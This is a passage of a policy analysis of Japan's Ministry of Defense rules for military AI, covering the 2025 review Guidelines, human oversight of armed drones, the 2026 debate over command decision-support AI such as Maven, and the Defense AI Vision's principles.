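| Fairness | The team has looked for bias in the data and model and can reduce it |
| Verifiability and transparency | The team records its methods and data, and someone is accountable for explaining them |
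| Reliability and effectiveness | Tests use several measures and data that resemble real operations |
| Safety | The design includes mechanisms that make malfunctions and serious accidents less likely |
| Legal compliance | The design includes measures to keep use within the law and internal rules |

The ministry automatically cancels a project only if it fails the legal and policy review. A design that fails the technical review presumably goes back for more work, but the text does not specify how many times a team may try again or which failures should end a project. The ministry left the detailed review procedures to separate rules.

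The Guidelines do not cover finished equipment that Japan buys, including foreign drones, or the use of a weapon after its development ends, when the units take over managing risk. They therefore leave out much of the retraining that the ministry planned in 2024, although an updated model could behave differently from the one the reviewers approved.

### A drone project under the rules

Research by Japan's Ministry of Defense on putting AI aboard drones runs from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2027, according to the ministry's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025). Because the research was already under way when the Guidelines came out, it fell under an exception under which the ministry would decide case by case how to treat such projects, depending on how far along they were. The exception would not cover new projects, which might include a drone to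 accompany Japan's next fighter. The ministry requested about ¥4.9 billion for that drone for fiscal 2026.

Suppose a new unarmed drone uses AI to label vehicles on the ground as trucks or missile launchers and sends the pictures to an operator. The drone is low-risk, and the team checks its own work.

If the designers added a missile and used the AI's labels to aim it, the project would need a legal and policy review, because a wrong label could send the missile at a truck carrying civilians' heating oil. The ministry would have to cancel the project if the drone would search for people and kill them without any human involvement. If an operator had to examine and approve every shot, the concept would have a good chance of passing.

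The technical reviewers would then want evidence that this approval was a real check on the AI. The design would have to define the roles of the AI and the operator, and include some protection against the operator simply accepting the AI's label. Tests would need images like those the drone would capture in use, perhaps of launchers under snow or camouflage. The operator would also need a way to deal with faults discovered later.

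Japan's Ministry of Defense suggested software and questionnaires for these checks in an annex, taking most of them from a toolkit that the US Department of Defense published. One program estimates how uncertain a model is and whether an input falls outside the model's normal range. Such a program could warn the operator that the AI's training data included no launcher like this one. The annex is only for reference, so teams do not have to use it.

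Some of the suggested tools are poorly suited to weapons. The fairness tools check for unequal treatment by race, sex or age. A drone that recognises launchers well in summer but badly in winter has a different kind of bias, and its engineers would need other tests to detect it.

### Human involvement in the Guidelines

For the armed drone, the 2025 Guidelines make human involvement much more concrete than the Basic Policy did. Designers must write down the operator's role and responsibilities, and reviewers must check them before the SDF uses the weapon. But the requirement still depends on the word "appropriate". The ministry did not set a minimum time for a decision or specify whether a person must approve each attack.

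In *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*, the lawyer Mayu Arimoto (2025) explained the usual terms for levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", a person must confirm an action before the AI carries it out. With a human "on the loop", the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody is involved. Arimoto wrote that proposals to ban autonomous weapons are mainly about "out of the loop" systems.

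The ministry's test clearly excludes a lethal weapon with nobody involved, but it does not specify which of the other two arrangements is required. An operator who has four seconds to stop an attack is on the loop, and the review panel would have to decide whether four seconds is enough. The Guidelines do not require the ministry to publish such decisions, so companies and the public may not learn what the panel accepts. That makes the rules less predictable for businesses than Nakatani promised.

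Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote that its test for human involvement reflects current policy and that it might revise the test if international discussions produced a new approach that Japan thought it should follow. Japan's disarmament delegation noted that in 2024 the UN secretary-general had repeated a call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. Arimoto thought progress under the weapons convention was difficult because its members decide by consensus, which lets a few cautious states hold up binding rules.

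The classification step leaves a larger gap for AI that advises commanders. Officials have to ask whether the AI affects a destructive function within the same system. Read literally, this test would make a program low-risk if it recommended targets on a headquarters screen but had no connection to a weapon. An armed drone with a single missile would go through both reviews, but the program's developers would check their own work, even though a commander might use the program's advice to direct dozens of attacks.

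## The 2026 dispute over command AI and the policy's replacement

In 2026 the Ministry of Defense tried to acquire software that helps a headquarters choose targets, a kind of program that its 2025 Guidelines barely cover. Communist members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, objected. In late November the ministry revised the Basic Policy and renamed it the Defense AI Vision.

### Why the ministry wanted AI in command

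Some of the pressure came from the Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry. In April the board (2026) wrote in *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* that AI could now combine huge amounts of information in real time, predict how a situation would develop and propose courses of action. The board wanted Japan to adopt such AI faster. It noted that its views were not the ministry's official view, but the ministry made a similar case over the following months.

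The Ministry of Defense had also become more pessimistic about staffing. Its June 2026 briefing, *Transformation of Defense Capabilities*, called a smaller SDF "unavoidable in the mid- to long-term".

On 3 August Japan's Ministry of Defense reviewed the 2022 strategy. It found that progress had been steady but that conditions had changed faster than the government expected in 2022, so continuing the same strategy might not deter a future attack. The review was preparation for rewriting the three security documents (the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program) by the end of 2026.

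The ministry's main example was the US-Israeli war with Iran. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, the ministry said in its analysis of 4 September that AI had helped American forces choose targets and means of attack, decide faster and operate far more efficiently. Iran responded with large numbers of drones and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the Middle East's oil. The ministry concluded that the SDF must keep up with the speed of American decisions.

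The ministry was particularly interested in Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It cited an American official's testimony that Maven had cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from hours to minutes. The ministry also said that in the strikes on Iran, Maven had drafted plans for which units, munitions and routes to use, according to Akahata's *「敵基地攻撃」にＡＩ活用* (2026). Akahata is the Communist Party's newspaper and opposes the plan.

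The testimony comes from the side that uses Maven, and it concerns only speed. It does not show how often Maven's targets were correct, or how much of the time saved was due to AI rather than better networks.

The ministry's worry about a gap with the United States is easier to support. If an American headquarters can choose a target in ten minutes and a Japanese one needs three hours, the two will struggle to divide targets between them while defending Japan together.

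### A decision support system for the joint command

On 31 August Japan's Ministry of Defense published its budget request for fiscal 2027. It lists AI first among nine priorities, ahead of unmanned assets and long-range missiles.

The main AI project is a decision support system for the Joint Operations Command, the headquarters that directs all three branches. The system would combine and analyse data, show the current situation and help select targets. The ministry wanted it soon, so it proposed using existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese technology.

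The ministry left the price open, as it did for many projects that depended on the new security documents, and planned to settle it during budget talks later in the year. The total request of ¥8.9 trillion, which the Associated Press reported in Newsday, was therefore provisional.

Three weeks earlier, Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026) had reported that the government was considering putting AI developed in Japan at the core of the command system and linking it to advanced American AI. One candidate was a system from Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup. The two versions of the plan are compatible if the ministry buys a foreign system first and adds a Japanese model later, but the budget request does not set out such a sequence.

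The request includes an "AI orchestrator", a platform that would manage several AI models and assign each task to the most suitable one based on the task's difficulty and secrecy. This would make it easier to replace one model with another, but it would help much less if Japan depended on a foreign company for the surrounding system, which stores the data and displays the map.

Japan's Ministry of Defense still sorted its AI projects by the seven fields of 2024. The projects include video analysis to help ships' lookouts, ¥300 million for forecasting demand for supplies, and ¥9.7 billion for the drone that would accompany Japan's next fighter. The drone figure is already about twice the previous year's request, and further sums for all three projects were still to be settled. The ministry described the drone as making judgments autonomously, using the word *handan* as it had in 2024.

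### The first objections in the Diet

The Diet debate began before the budget request. On 8 July Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the House of Councillors, asked about news reports that the SDF was considering Palantir's system. According to Akahata, he argued that the system would draw the SDF into the American chain of command and might lead Japan to attack first, contrary to its exclusively defense-oriented policy. He also cited the Basic Policy's statement on fully autonomous lethal weapons and said a contract with Palantir should be out of the question.

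A ministry official replied that the ministry had not decided to introduce the system, but did not rule out a purchase. The official added that it was important to promote AI so that Japan and the United States could respond together.

Daimon's appeal to the Basic Policy was weak because a system that advises a commander is not a fully autonomous weapon. He had a stronger point when he asked whether Japan would have much choice of supplier. The SDF trains with American forces that use Palantir's AI, and the more the ministry values working with them, the stronger the case for buying the same product. Daimon also said that Britain, Germany and France had signed contracts with Palantir and then dropped them, partly for fear of hampering their own command. Akahata gives no details of these contracts, so it is hard to tell how similar they were.

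The government's 2022 strategy allows Japan to strike an enemy's territory only in response to an attack, not preemptively. A new computer system does not change that rule, but it could affect how people apply it, because someone has to judge whether an attack has begun, perhaps within minutes and based on an AI's analysis of satellite images.

The system might also make Japan less dependent on the United States. Japan had started deploying long-range missiles, but the ministry admitted in August that its satellites and command functions were still limited. Akahata took this to mean that Japan could not use the missiles without American information and command. If so, a system under Japanese control could reduce that dependence, provided that Japan also had its own data to put into it.

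Searches found no questions about command AI from other parties in 2026. The official minutes may contain some, and fuller ministry answers than Akahata printed.

Chinese state media were suspicious of the plan for Japanese-made AI. Kankan News (2026), part of a state-owned media group in Shanghai, claimed in the headline of *日本拟为自卫队引入国产AI* that Japan was using talk of sovereignty to hide its ambitions.

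### What the Defense AI Vision contains

In October, Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi told the Diet that he intended to revise the Basic Policy in light of the new security documents, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (*Япония представит новую концепцию применения ИИ в сфере обороны*, 2026). On 15 November he acknowledged that the policy was only about two years old but said that AI changes rapidly and "we will not hesitate to make a necessary revision" (Jiji Press, *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov*, 2026).

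The ministry published the Vision on 27 November. The next day, 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026) summarised it chapter by chapter. The ministry kept the earlier ideas on human involvement, data and staff, but wanted to move from separate uses of AI to changing how the whole SDF works.

The Vision also covers two newer kinds of AI. AI agents connect to several systems and carry out a series of steps with some authority of their own, while "physical AI" perceives and acts through robots.

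The ministry summed up its goals as three shifts. It wants to turn information quickly into decisions and action, to have people command and take responsibility, and to choose its own AI and keep improving it. It then set five principles:

- People hold judgment and responsibility.
- The ministry uses AI responsibly and within international and Japanese law. Here it repeated that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons.
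- AI must be safe, reliable and transparent, and someone must be accountable for it.
- The ministry must be able to keep using the technology and data it needs, under its own control.
- Each project starts from a mission, and the ministry introduces AI quickly and then improves it.

The Vision has seven areas of use, like the 2024 policy, but it no longer lists target detection separately. Information analysis now includes sorting radar tracks and satellite images. A new area covers education, training and work in several languages on missions abroad. The other five are command and control, unmanned assets, cybersecurity, logistics and office work.

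The ministry wrote that it wanted to connect uses of AI rather than increase their number, from the first information to a person's decision and the movement and supply of units. In 2024 it had mentioned a similar chain, from sensor to commander, only as an example.

### What changed from 2024

| | Basic Policy (2024) | Defense AI Vision (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Ensure human involvement | People set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it and can step in; they bear final responsibility |
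| Advice to commanders | Keep logs where reasonable | Show a proposal's assumptions, sources, certainty and limits where possible |
| AI already in use | Retrain with new data | Also monitor it, re-evaluate it and restore an earlier version if necessary |
| Data | List holdings and set common formats | Make the list a top priority; use allied and international standards |
| Staff | Train three kinds of specialist and give users the basics | Teach everyone AI's limits; use engineers who link units and developers |
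| Suppliers | Rely on private firms for expertise | Avoid relying too heavily on any one firm; check that data can be moved |
| Leadership | A bureau chief also oversees data | The digital chief also oversees AI and data |

The change in advice to commanders fills a gap in the 2024 policy, which did not require a system to show how certain it was. The Vision's wording, "where possible", still lets developers omit this information.

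The Vision is more specific than the Basic Policy on automation bias. It calls for training and says people should compare an AI's proposal with other information and their own expertise before accepting it. The ministry wants AI to narrow down the information and options first, so that people have less to read and more time for this comparison. But a commander who sees only what the AI has selected would find it hard to notice what it left out.

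The ministry became bolder about generative AI. It would consider using AI even on highly sensitive information once protections are in place, and it wants staff who know the work to build simple applications themselves. It also doesn't want people to avoid AI because they are unsure whether they may use it. This requires clear rules on permitted tools and information, which the 2024 policy lacked.

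Funding for training may increase. For fiscal 2027, Japan's Ministry of Defense requested at least ¥500 million to start teaching data and AI at the SDF's communications and cyber school. That is far more than the AI adoption project, a different programme, spent on courses in fiscal 2024, and it is enough to pay for more than introductory classes.

The ministry also accepted a complaint from its 2025 spending review. It would now judge success by changes in the work itself, such as better and faster decisions, less danger for personnel and lower total costs, rather than by the number of AI projects. It planned to decide at set points whether to continue, expand, change or end each project. This will be hardest for the joint command's system, because the ministry admitted at the review that it had trouble measuring AI's effect on command.

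### Depending on a supplier

The journalist Kojima (2026), in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか*, thought the principle on controlling technology and data was probably the most notable part of the Vision. The ministry wants to be able to update, improve, stop or replace a product by its own decision. Before committing to a product, it would check whether it could take its data and specifications to another supplier when the contract ends. It would also count the full cost, including re-evaluation and the time people spend correcting the AI.

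The ministry wrote that autonomy does not mean making everything in Japan. It also promised to make Japanese and American AI work together more easily, while keeping Japan's power to decide for itself. Kojima thought this aim difficult while American companies dominate the market, and guessed that the ministry expected to use American models but wanted to stay free to stop using them.

That freedom will be hardest to keep in the command system. The ministry wants the system early and wants it to work with American forces, which leaves few suppliers and little time to bargain. If it buys a foreign system and staff spend five years entering maps, target files and unit records, another company's software may not be able to read the links between them, even if the contract lets Japan export the data. The headquarters would also have to retrain its people while staying ready for war. The ministry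 would need to test moving to another system before signing, while it can still reject the contract.

Money may also be tight, and a second supplier kept as a backup is the kind of expense that officials cut first. According to a Kyodo News report that Kojima cited, the government was considering just under ¥60 trillion for defense over five years from fiscal 2027, compared with the ministry's estimate of ¥70–80 trillion.

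### Who answers for a mistake

The revised wording on the role of humans drew the most attention. The 2024 policy required human involvement, whereas under the Vision "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", in the words of *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo News report in The Straits Times. The report called this stronger language on human oversight.

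The replacement policy is stronger on responsibility, but it could mean that people check less. The ministry wants people to set an AI's purpose and authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and step in when necessary, rather than merely confirm what it produces. This is "on-the-loop" supervision, which doesn't require a person to approve each action. The ministry was stricter about command and control, writing that it did not want a system in which AI makes the decisions. On-the-loop supervision seems more likely for drones and cyber defence, where events move faster.

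Four days after the Vision came out, Taku Yamazoe, another Communist member of the House of Councillors, asked who would take responsibility if AI led to a wrong order or action. A ministry official said only that the ministry would continue to study the question, Akahata reported.

The largest gap in the Vision is that it does not settle who is responsible when several people contribute to a mistake. In a hypothetical case, the joint command's system proposes 40 targets in an hour, and an officer approves them all, spending 90 seconds on each. One proves to be a school. The officer approved the strike, but a superior set the pace, a contractor updated the model the week before, and an analyst supplied an old map. All four are human, so the principle does not help to decide which of them should answer for the deaths.

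Yamazoe raised a similar case, saying that the ministry had praised Maven in its material for making rapid attacks possible in Iran, although news reports had blamed excessive reliance on it for the mistaken bombing of a school. Akahata does not name those reports or record a reply to this point. Yamazoe also asked whether the ministry approved of preemptive attacks, since it had credited AI with helping to locate Iranian officials whom the attackers meant to kill. The head of the Defense Policy Bureau replied that the material was not an assessment under international law.

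That is a reasonable answer about the law, because a military can study how a system performed without endorsing the war. But anyone studying Maven as a model for Japan needs to examine its errors as closely as its speed.

Yamazoe wanted the ministry to abandon command AI and wanted Japan to lead efforts toward a binding international agreement on autonomous weapons. The Vision promises only that Japan will take an active and constructive part in shaping principles and norms.

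The Vision refers to the ministry's existing rules for equipment that uses AI. The 2025 Guidelines would probably not cover the joint command's system, because Japan would buy it as a finished product and it would not be part of a weapon. The Vision's principles on testing and monitoring would still apply, but they do not create a review panel that could reject the system.

The ministry left budgets, deadlines and the powers of its new data office for later. An implementation plan is to give each priority project a responsible official, a schedule, resources and measures of success. 日本時事新聞 noted that the plan should also show in which missions, and at what stage, a person supervises the AI or can step in. The official in charge of a project may not be the person accountable for a wrong target, so the plan would have to name both.
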